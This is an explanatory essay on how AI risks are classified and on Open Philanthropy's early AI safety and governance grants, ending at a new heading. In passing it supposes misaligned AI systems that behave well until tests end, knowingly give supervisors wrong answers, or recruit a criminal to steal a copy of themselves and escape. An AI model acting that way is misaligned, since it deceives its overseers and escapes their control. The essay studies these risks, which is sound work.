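On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart, and he said no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as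 Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff were also moving to safety work.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, expected a much smaller effect on the danger. Their median estimate, reported by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they thought their model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can make up most of the lost time.

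The delay might have benefits that the estimate leaves out, since six weeks of better security and alignment work could make the next model safer even if equally capable models arrived almost on schedule. But a delay that slows progress so little is also weak evidence that a company can resist a race. Some readers of the announcement suspected that it didn't slow progress at all. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway.

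Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thought this hopelessly inadequate and compared it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland was more positive about the 14-day wait than about the training delay. If the company kept to it throughout a period of very fast progress, he expected it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

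### Why companies can't easily agree to slow down

If no company wants to slow down much on its own, several could agree to do it together, but American antitrust law makes that risky because it restricts agreements between competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI that month. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

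The suit's allegations are unproven, but even the threat of a suit could discourage companies from making deals like those that would help both teams in the Armstrong model. Amodei had already written that some useful coordination would be legally difficult without government support. A law that applied to every company would avoid this problem and also restrain competitors who see no reason to slow down.

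In his November essay, Amodei proposed that such a law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He thought making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

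## Can these risks be kept apart from accidental misalignment?

Unlike misalignment, misuse requires a person with bad aims, which affects who should work on each problem and how. The distinction is much less useful for explaining a disaster, because the same disaster can involve an aggressive government, a race with a rival and a faulty AI system.

### An obedient AI system can still serve a tyrant

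Either a terrorist or an AI system pursuing the wrong goal might release an engineered virus. Karnofsky feared much the same harm from misuse and accidents, since he thought a misaligned system could also put powerful technologies to "problematic purposes". Misuse and accidents require different precautions, even though the victims might never learn which had happened.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's precautions against misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, a developer can limit dangerous models to vetted users, watch for suspicious requests and train models to refuse them. To prevent misalignment, the developer has to judge work that may be too hard for people to check, so it needs help from other AI systems. Staff can test their defences against misuse by playing the attacker, but it is harder to play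 a misaligned model, which might behave well until the tests are over.

The two problems also call for different experts. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, noted that people who worried about misuse looked for lessons in fields such as biotechnology, where the same research can help or harm, while those who worried about accidents turned to machine learning scientists and engineers.

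Solving misalignment completely would still leave the danger of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that an aligned AI system would help whoever controlled it, even someone who wanted to rule the world. A misaligned system would be less useful to a dictator, who couldn't rely on it to carry out a long plan.

Better alignment can therefore increase the risk of misuse while making the world safer overall. Suppose developers have a 50 percent chance of being able to control a very powerful AI system. If they can't control it, there is a 50 percent chance that it causes a catastrophe. If they can, there is a 10 percent chance that whoever controls it uses it to cause one. Research might then change the risks like this:

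| Chance that people can control the system | Risk from accidents | Risk from misuse | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

These numbers are invented, but they strengthen Karnofsky's argument that progress against accidents could free attention for misuse. In the example, attention has to shift, because misuse grows from a sixth of the total risk to nearly two-thirds as control improves from 50 to 90 percent.

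The total risk falls only because an uncontrolled system is more dangerous than the people who would control it. That might no longer be true if dozens of governments and private groups had such systems and any one of them could cause a catastrophe.

### Do alignment techniques help the wrong people?

Developers train many chatbots with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers of the kind those people prefer. The method doesn't depend on whose preferences these are. A developer could reward a model for refusing to help build a bomb, or for helping the secret police find dissidents.

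Researchers at Anthropic developed a variant called constitutional AI, in which an AI system does the rating. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the researchers acknowledged the method would make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but this gives limited protection. Users keep finding wordings that get around the training, and anyone who can train the model further can easily undo it. It doesn't restrain developers themselves, who can leave it out.

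Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this a trade-off rather than a strict dilemma, because some research could make an AI takeover less likely without helping people misuse AI. For example, developers might give AI systems goals with clear limits. A system with the goal "have fun tonight" would have little reason to seek power, whereas more power would always help a system with the goal "maximize pleasure." Developers might also align a system with the interests of everyone it could affect, so that no owner could turn it against other people. Governments would probably resist this, because they will want the powerful systems they pay for to put them first.

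There is still little evidence that alignment techniques have made a catastrophe through misuse more likely. These techniques make AI more useful to defenders as well as attackers, and much of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument concerns systems far more powerful than those available when they wrote. Their argument is most convincing about misuse by developers and governments, because refusal training can't protect anyone from the people who decide whether to use it.

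### Harm without a villain or a malfunction

By 2019, "accident or misuse" had become a common way to divide the risks of AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this division directs attention to the last step before the harm, when someone misuses a system or the system fails. They wanted people to look at the earlier incentives and circumstances that lead to dangerous decisions. Researchers now call risks that arise from these conditions structural risks.

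One of their examples is the European railway system of 1914. Because the timetables depended on one another, a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped cause the First World War. Historians still debate how important this was. But if the railways did contribute, they were working as intended, and nobody had to misuse them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. A less malicious user or a more careful engineer would have prevented many harms. In other situations the risk would have stayed about the same, because the next person would have faced the same pressures. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide.

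Competition can also cause what looks like a simple accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an overly sensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

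Someone was still to blame in the Uber case. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about existential risk on the forum LessWrong, a commenter took the objection to be that much of the danger might come from negligence, which is neither innocent nor malicious. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like a claim that no particular person or organisation had done wrong. But the Uber case had a structural cause and also involved a bad decision that the engineers could have refused to make.

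Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, had raised a related problem in *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He expected armed forces to lose control of complex new technologies, including AI, through "accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage". An emergent effect comes from the way the parts of a system interact and may not be present in any single part. In the Flash Crash of 2010, for example, trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and an engineer who tested each program separately might have found no fault in any of them.

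Sabotage requires an enemy, but Danzig grouped it with accidents because he was concerned with whether armed forces could keep control of their technology. He saw that a defence against attack could make accidents more likely. The United States wants better weapons than its rivals partly to deter them, but deterrence doesn't prevent accidents, and rivals soon acquire similar technology and may spend less on safety. He therefore wanted the United States to help its rivals control their systems through agreed reporting, common contingency plans and treaties. He admitted that nobody could reliably estimate the risks.

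### One war with several causes

Imagine a government that wants to intimidate a neighbouring country and is developing AI software that detects missile attacks and recommends a response. Its engineers ask for another year of testing. Then its spies report that a rival power will have similar software within months, along with better ways to find hidden missile launchers. The government puts its own software into service immediately. During a crisis, the software misidentifies an unfamiliar military exercise as an attack and recommends launching missiles. The government has only a few minutes to decide, and it follows the recommendation.

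This war fits every class of risk that Karnofsky and Dewey worried about:

- It was an accident, because the software did something that its operators did not want.
- It was misuse, because an aggressive government wanted AI so that it could threaten others.
- It came from a shift in power, because the government feared that its missiles would soon be vulnerable.
- It came from a race, because the government gave up a year of testing to keep pace with its rival.

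Each description suggests something that might have prevented the war, such as better software, a less aggressive government, secure missiles or an agreement to test for longer. The race is probably the most realistic part. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents and thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

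The war may also count as structural, depending on the definition. Shah and colleagues apply the term to harms that could not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour or improving one system. More reliable software would have prevented this war, so it isn't structural in their sense. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the idea more broadly, to find the pressures behind harms that look like ordinary accidents or misuse. Their version is more useful here, because an investigator who uses it would still ask why the government was in such a hurry, even after finding the fault in the software.

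### Should developers publish their work?

Publishing AI research can stop a small group from gaining too much power, but it can also help a lone attacker. Dewey described this conflict in 2017 and called his analysis of it "shallow".

Bostrom's more detailed analysis from the same year, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, separates the "control problem" of making AI do what its designers intend from the "political problem" of getting the people it empowers to use it for the common good.

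Openness can help with the political problem, because one developer is less likely to get far enough ahead to dominate the others if everyone can use the same algorithms. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, and argued that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom thought openness could sometimes make domination more likely. If everyone shares what they know and only one more insight is needed to build superintelligence, a very small group might find that insight and win the race.

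Openness makes the control problem harder because it narrows the gap between competitors. Bostrom imagines one safety measure that takes six months to install after the rest of an AI system is ready, and another that makes the system run a hundred times slower. A developer with a long lead could use either measure and stay ahead, but one whose rivals were only weeks behind might have to give up its lead.

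Openness also gives more groups access to advanced AI, which is especially dangerous if attack is much easier than defence. Bostrom's example is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but extremely expensive to protect against. Suppose each group that can make it has an independent 5 percent chance of releasing it, whether through malice or carelessness. The chance that at least one group releases it is then 23 percent with five groups and 92 percent with 50.

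Developers can avoid part of the conflict by choosing what to publish. Bostrom reached different conclusions about different kinds of information:

| What developers share | Why it might help | Why it might do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and code | One group is less likely to monopolise AI | The race becomes closer and more groups get powerful systems |
| Safety techniques | Outsiders can improve them and rivals can use them | They may reveal other technical secrets |
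| Current abilities and expected progress | Governments and the public can prepare | Competitors may race harder |
| Goals and plans for governing AI | Rivals may have less reason to fear one another | Bostrom mentions no major danger |

Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it didn't reveal too much else. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a method that makes AI more obedient also helps a developer with bad aims. Sharing such methods is probably still right in most cases, because a dictator with an AI system nobody could control would endanger everyone.

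Developers could also publish freely now and become secretive when AI gets more dangerous. Bostrom noted that this would avoid some of the drawbacks of openness but also lose an important benefit. If developers can stop sharing whenever they like, their openness today doesn't guarantee that others will benefit from advanced AI later.

A similar conflict affects competition between countries. In a 2025 essay on Coefficient Giving's site, Open Philanthropy's leaders wrote that it was very important for democracies to maintain their advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. That advantage could make domination by a dictatorship less likely, but efforts to keep it could intensify the race. A long lead would reduce the risk of accidents only if the leading country was willing to use some of that time for safety work.

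### The newer classifications

Allan Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind and co-wrote its 2025 paper with Shah and colleagues. They identify four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what the AI system knows. A misaligned system might give its supervisors an answer it knows is wrong. A system running a power grid would make a mistake if it overloaded a transmission line without knowing that the line needed maintenance.

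The word "accident" has become confusing as a result. Karnofsky used it mainly for misalignment. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the paper, it listed misalignment and accidents separately, and used "accidents" for what the paper calls mistakes. Estimates of "accident risk" from 2016 and 2025 could therefore refer to different risks.

Shah and colleagues grouped risks that call for similar precautions, but they warn that the groups overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself. The same good security measures could also stop both a thief and an AI system that tried to escape, and Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring and access limits for both misuse and misalignment.

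Their definition of misuse covers only harm that a user causes against the developer's wishes, so it leaves out an important case, in which an AI company's leaders use its systems to seize power. This isn't misalignment either, because the systems are doing what the developer wants. The insiders in Davidson's work on AI-enabled coups could therefore fall outside both definitions.

The paper doesn't cover structural risks in any detail because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create alone. This is a reasonable limit for a company's technical plan, but it isn't evidence that the risks are small.

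The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into three broad groups, malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which resemble Karnofsky's misuse, accident and other risks. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The report has no separate risk heading for races or for war between states.

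In its 2025 essay, Open Philanthropy was most concerned about extreme misuse, loss of control over AI agents, and rapid changes that strain institutions and threaten global security. The last concern includes rivals escalating a crisis by mistake, a danger Karnofsky had left out in 2016.

| Danger | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | International report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses AI to attack people | Misuse | Extreme misuse | Malicious use |
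| An AI system pursues a goal nobody intended | Misalignment | Loss of control | Malfunctions |
| An AI system makes an ordinary error | Mistakes | No separate pathway | Malfunctions |
| Rapid military change leads to war by mistake | Structural risks | Rapid change | No separate heading |
| Many people lose their jobs | Structural risks | No separate pathway | Systemic risks |

### Losing influence without a takeover

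Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that people could lose control of their future even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people some influence over them. As AI does more of the work, these institutions have less reason to serve people's interests. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, so even a reluctant company is under pressure to replace them with AI.

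Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison, because a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' work and taxes can often ignore them more easily. Davidson's coup plotters would deliberately exploit AI's ability to replace people. In the argument for gradual disempowerment, people lose their influence through many separate decisions, even if nobody wants that result.

When Open Philanthropy described losing control, it warned that "we may hand over critical decisions faster than we can safely manage". People might hand over those decisions because the AI systems work well, so more reliable systems could speed up the handover.

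The outcome isn't inevitable. People could still vote, own companies, use AI advisers to warn them about what was happening, and pass laws that kept important decisions in human hands. The argument is strongest where competition discourages such laws. A country that keeps people in charge of its economy might fall behind one that doesn't, and then face the same pressure as a company with human managers. But the full argument concerns a future in which AI can replace most human work, so nobody can yet test whether political institutions would resist.

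### Dividing the work and counting the risks

Sorting the risks into separate classes is useful for deciding who should work on each. Machine learning researchers can study why a model disobeys its operators, while people who understand diplomacy can work on agreements between rivals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted more historians and social scientists to join them, because scholars in those fields study how bad outcomes can happen without anyone intending them. Two groups may work to prevent the same disaster, but that does little harm.

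Adding up the risks from each class can overstate the total, because a catastrophe can have more than one cause. Suppose forecasters examine 1,000 possible futures and find a catastrophe in 100 of them. A malfunction contributes to 70 of these catastrophes, a race to 50 and deliberate misuse to 30. Adding the three figures gives a risk of 15 percent, but the actual risk is 10 percent.

The overlap also makes it hard to say how much good a grant has done. If 40 of the catastrophes required both a race and a malfunction, ending either races or malfunctions would prevent all 40, and a funder that ended both could count them only once. In other cases, removing one cause might achieve very little. If a careful company leaves a race and a careless one replaces it, the disaster may happen anyway.

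It is therefore more useful for a funder to ask how much a project would reduce the total risk than whether misuse or misalignment is worse. In the imagined war, an agreement giving both governments another year to test their software might have prevented the accident, even if no machine learning researcher had worked on the agreement.

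## Where did the first money go, from 2015 to 2018?

Most of Open Philanthropy's early AI money went to technical safety research and to OpenAI. In his 2016 case, Karnofsky was particularly interested in ways to prevent misuse, and he expected to fund independent analysis of strategy and policy. Open Philanthropy spent only small sums on such analysis, and none of its dedicated policy grants had the misuse of AI as its main stated subject.

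### Technical research came first

Open Philanthropy's first grant supplemented Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run research and outreach group. In 2015 the institute held a competition for research on making AI safe and beneficial, and nearly 300 teams applied. Musk's gift would cover about $6 million of awards in that round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because its staff thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Of the 37 winning projects, several tried to teach AI systems what people prefer, one studied how to keep AI-driven weapons under human control, and another set up an Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy.

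Karnofsky reported about $11 million in AI grants in the following year's review, *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. Half of it, $5.56 million, went to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell. The Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms got $2.4 million and MIRI got $500,000. These three technical grants made up about three-quarters of the total. The Future of Humanity Institute received about $2 million. Karnofsky wrote that the grants had focused on making room for technical safety research in universities and on "shovel-ready" support for existing organisations.

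A year later, the total had risen to about $40 million, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*. OpenAI accounted for $30 million, and three grants for technical safety research came to another $6.5 million. The largest of the three was $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That left about $3.5 million for everything else.

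### What Open Philanthropy wanted from OpenAI

In early 2017 OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, asked Open Philanthropy for money to do safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a much bigger proposal to give $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work. Karnofsky would also join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

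Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected most of the grant's benefit to come from this partnership, not from the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, intensive analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

The case for the partnership started from the idea that a few organisations at the frontier of AI would matter a great deal. They could give safety researchers somewhere to work, make the subject more respectable and influence policy discussions if transformative AI seemed close. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred to be close to an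 important developer and respond to whatever happened.

Open Philanthropy therefore made the grant for reasons of both strategy and technical safety, and it could use the influence it was buying for either. But the $30 million was general support for OpenAI, which at the time mostly did technical research to advance AI. A board seat could affect how the organisation behaved, but the grant was very different from funding governance research directly.

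The explanation doesn't discuss whether paying a leading developer might speed up a race, though Karnofsky had warned about racing ten months earlier. It also has no section on risks and reservations, although Open Philanthropy wrote one for each of its much smaller grants to the Future of Humanity Institute and the economist Robin Hanson.

Open Philanthropy discussed an earlier disagreement with OpenAI about openness. OpenAI had at first emphasised distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought developers might need to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer saw any clear disagreement. When an audience member suggested that the grant was a big bet on openness, Dewey said it wasn't. He said OpenAI treated openness as a starting point and would not release something it expected to have horrible consequences.

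Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure was proper, but it didn't remove the conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to decide which AI organisations were most important, and two of those advisers worked for one of the organisations it picked.

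Hoffman (2017), an early critic, wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. This was right by a wide margin, since the grants of the previous two years totaled only about $12 million. Hoffman suggested that OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement. If so, the grant may have had effects beyond those of the money and Karnofsky's work on the board, since other people might trust OpenAI more once a funder known for worrying about AI had backed it.

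### The grants for strategy and policy

In 2020 Muehlhauser listed every grant that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for its effect on AI governance. He sorted them by how much of each one he thought had supported governance work, and stressed that these were rough guesses. The grants before 2019 were:

| Year | Recipient | Sum | Purpose | Share for governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | More awards in a research competition | Under 35% |
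| 2016 | Robin Hanson, George Mason University | $277,435 | Scenarios in which no single group controls AI | Over 90% |
| 2016 | Electronic Frontier Foundation | $199,000 | Preliminary work on policy questions | 35–90% |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 | Strategic questions | 35–90% |
| 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute | $1,995,425 | Reserves and new staff | Under 35% |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | General support and a partnership | 35–90% |
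| 2017 | UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | Fellows, research and meetings on governance | Over 90% |
| 2017 | Allan Dafoe, Yale | $299,320 | Global politics of advanced AI | Over 90% |
| 2017 | Center for a New American Security | $260,000 | Richard Danzig's report, a workshop and speeches | Over 90% |
| 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | Mainly a competition for technical research | Under 35% |
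| 2018 | Future of Humanity Institute | $12,250,810 | AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy | Under 35% |
| 2018 | 80,000 Hours | $510,000 | Career advice | Under 35% |
| 2018 | Allan Dafoe, Oxford | $429,770 | Global politics of advanced AI, continued | Over 90% |
| 2018 | Center for a New American Security | $400,352 | More outreach by Danzig | Over 90% |
| 2018 | Wilson Center | $400,000 | AI policy seminars in Washington | Over 90% |
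| 2018 | AI Impacts | $100,000 | Strategic questions, continued | 35–90% |

Muehlhauser's list also includes two general-support grants to the Future of Life Institute, from 2016 and 2018, which the table and the estimates below leave out.

The seven grants that he marked as over 90 percent governance add up to $3.6 million over the whole period, slightly less than MIRI's single 2017 grant.

Apart from OpenAI, the biggest recipient was the Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy (2017) knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about AI, and considered Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of the subject so far. Of the £1.62 million it gave in 2017, £1 million went into reserves so that the institute could hire people without waiting for its next academic grant, and the rest was for junior staff. Open Philanthropy worried that the institute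 had little experience of policy analysis and advocacy, and that more money might not increase Bostrom's own output, since his work already had funding.

The largest grant wholly for governance went to two law professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re. According to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law*, they planned to hire two fellows for three years, who would publish research and hold workshops. Dafoe, a political scientist, had a much smaller budget. Open Philanthropy paid for two full-time research assistants, some of his salary and travel costs, and his move to Oxford for a year. He stayed on at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Open Philanthropy gave him further support in 2018.

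Hanson proposed to spend three years studying a future in which AI develops through the steady accumulation of ordinary software and no single company or government dominates it. Many of the people who wrote about war worried about the opposite, a future in which someone gains a decisive lead. Open Philanthropy didn't necessarily think Hanson's scenario was the most likely one, but it wanted more careful studies of particular scenarios and hoped his would be a model for others. He already had an outline and would have turned to other work without the grant.

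Some early grants were tentative. Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2016) describes "preliminary work" on policy by Peter Eckersley at the digital rights group. The smallest grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts* (2017), was $32,000 for a research project on strategic questions about AI.

Danzig's grants come closest to the concerns about conflict and national security, but even the first was mainly about accidents. He had already drafted his report on how armed forces might lose control of new technology, and Open Philanthropy paid for him to finish it, host a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. It agreed with him that these officials should think more about accidents with complex technology, and thought they would listen to a former Navy secretary. A year later, it paid him to take the same ideas to other American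 officials and to security leaders abroad.

The first grant on the list went to the Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, for a series of AI policy seminars. Open Philanthropy hoped the seminars would inform decisions in Washington and help it find influential experts. By 2018 it was calling finding such experts a key part of its AI policy strategy.

### How large was the strategy share?

The best years for an estimate are 2016 and 2017, for which Karnofsky reported total AI spending of about $51 million. Mixed grants make the calculation difficult, so the estimate below uses Muehlhauser's ranges. A grant that he marked as 35–90 percent governance adds between 35 and 90 percent of its value, and a grant in his lowest group adds between 0 and 35 percent.

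Almost everything depends on how OpenAI counts:

| Treatment of the OpenAI grant | Money for governance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out altogether | $2.2–3.3 million of $21 million | 11–16% |
| Include it, but count none of it as governance | $2.2–3.3 million of $51 million | 4–6% |
| Count 35–90% of it as governance | $12.7–30.3 million of $51 million | 25–59% |

The middle row best measures how much money reached people studying strategy and policy, and it suggests a share of about 5 percent. Muehlhauser's range for OpenAI makes more sense as a measure of what Open Philanthropy hoped to influence. The first row shows how Open Philanthropy divided its money when it wasn't buying a partnership, and governance still received less than a sixth.

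These figures have two small mismatches, neither of which changes the result much. Karnofsky counted the Future of Humanity Institute's $2 million toward 2016, though Open Philanthropy announced the grant in March 2017. Open Philanthropy classed Danzig's work under global catastrophic risks in general, so the AI total may not include it.

The share may have risen in 2018. Open Philanthropy committed $12.25 million over three years to the Future of Humanity Institute for work on AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy, including the institute's Governance of AI programme. If close to 35 percent of this went to governance, that would be about $4.3 million, more than the seven dedicated grants combined. The true figure could be far lower, since much of the money was for biosecurity and a training programme.

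Grant sizes also understate how much strategy work was going on. Dafoe's first grant, less than a tenth the size of MIRI's, supported a professor and two full-time assistants. A funder could take strategy seriously and still spend much less on it than on machine learning. But research costs alone can't explain why Open Philanthropy found only a handful of people to fund.

### No department for AI strategy

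By 2017, Dewey saw the whole AI programme as an effort to build research fields. He thought transformative AI was much more likely to turn out well if experts had been working on it for years and criticising one another's ideas than if it arrived as a surprise, when few people had spent their careers thinking about it. A funder can at least measure whether a field is growing, even though it can't test which grants helped.

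He knew what to do in machine learning. A grant to a professor pays for doctoral students, who learn the subject and may later have students of their own. Workshops bring them together, and success at conferences gives them a reason to stay in the field. When Open Philanthropy offered fellowships to machine learning students in 2018, more than 180 applied. It awarded seven, at a total cost of about $1.2 million.

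AI strategy had no such supply of students, and Dewey was unsure how to build it without one. He called Open Philanthropy's activities in that field "pretty scattered and experimental". Staff were talking to government groups, think tanks and companies, and making a few grants to see who would do good work.

This explains the odd mix of recipients, from a law school to an economist writing about software. It also explains why the Future of Humanity Institute got so much of the money despite its limited policy experience. The institute already had researchers who cared about the question, so Open Philanthropy could support it immediately.

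### The fear of premature regulation

Karnofsky also worried that paying people to talk about misuse could lead to premature regulation. In 2016 he thought regulating AI immediately would probably be unhelpful or even harmful. It could slow useful systems that posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. Exaggerated warnings could also turn AI researchers against the whole subject.

The case for funding policy work anyway goes back to the 2015 report, in which Karnofsky's staff gave their reasons for guessing that support for the field would make unwarranted regulation less likely:

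- Careful study of the options should help governments regulate only when they need to.
- Governments might regulate AI whatever philanthropists did, and more study could make the rules better.
- Technical research was particularly unlikely to lead to regulation. If computer scientists seemed to be taking the risks seriously, other people might see less need for it.

Karnofsky added in 2016 that the subject had already attracted so much attention, some of it exaggerated, that premature regulation was a real possibility even if he did nothing. He was interested in supporting institutions that could judge publicly whether and when governments should step in. He thought their work would be useful even if they simply argued against regulation for the foreseeable future.

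These are sensible replies, but the staff offered theirs as guesses, without examples from other technologies. They also don't fully address incentives, because an institute whose job is to study AI regulation has a reason to keep people interested in it, however careful its research is. The point about computer scientists is an argument for technical grants, which would let a funder reduce the risk of accidents without encouraging calls for new laws.

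The fear may well have affected which policy work Open Philanthropy chose. The dedicated grants paid for academic research, seminars and talks to officials, and none paid for a public campaign. The fear is less convincing as the main reason the sums were so small, because when Open Philanthropy found people whose work it liked, such as Dafoe and Danzig, it soon gave them more. In 2018 it offered the Future of Humanity Institute up to £13.4 million, though part of that depended on the institute finding people to hire.

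## How did AI governance become a large funding area after 2019?

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The grant was about 15 times the size of Open Philanthropy's seven earlier dedicated governance grants combined. By 2025 the funder's governance team was giving away more than $140 million a year.

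### Advice for officials

Open Philanthropy had been looking for AI policy experts whom officials would listen to, and thought it had found one in Jason Matheny. He had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and sat on a national commission on AI that Congress created in 2018. Matheny's founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, and Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy. They planned to write reports and briefings, and prepare staff and students for government jobs.

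In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy explained that it made the grant because it expected more frequent calls for government action if AI kept improving quickly. Funding decisions and regulations could then do great good or harm, but the details were hard to foresee in 2019. A funder could still improve the advice officials would get when they had to decide.

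Open Philanthropy was particularly worried that national security officials often cared too much about having better technology than their rivals, a view it shared with Richard Danzig. Technological superiority doesn't prevent accidents or emergent effects such as arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country fires its weapons because it expects to lose them to an enemy attack. Open Philanthropy thought that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make these risks much worse.

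The CSET grant was Open Philanthropy's first very large grant justified partly by the danger of races and war between states. In 2016, Karnofsky had mentioned racing only as a cause of accidents. He had treated deliberate misuse as a main class of risk, but it appears only as background in the case for CSET.

CSET's plans also included tracking technology in "countries of interest to U.S. policy communities". After reading a good report on Chinese AI, officials might conclude that their fears were exaggerated, or they might race harder. Open Philanthropy did not list the risk of encouraging a race among its reservations, although it follows from its concern about superiority.

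Open Philanthropy listed four other concerns about supporting CSET. The risks of advanced AI might still be too speculative for anyone to give useful advice. CSET might draw attention to the subject and lead to premature regulation, which Karnofsky had also feared in 2016. New organisations often run into unexpected problems. And the plan depended so heavily on Matheny that Open Philanthropy said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

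### More than $100 million for CSET

Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021, while Matheny was still director. It continued its support after he left, adding $38.92 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. Including the earlier grant, the three grants total $101.92 million.

CSET gave a slightly different account, announcing that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million and brought total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. The $42 million is probably the August 2021 grant described another way, so adding both would count the same money twice. A difference of about $3 million remains unexplained, but the total is between $102 million and $105 million either way. CSET's director by the time of the announcement was Dewey Murdick, who had originally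 been in charge of data science.

CSET had more than 50 full-time staff at that point and had published over 120 reports. Some of its former employees had moved to the National Security Council, Congress and the White House science office. This was one of the aims of the original grant, though it doesn't show whether officials heeded the warning about superiority.

### The Nunn-Lugar precedent

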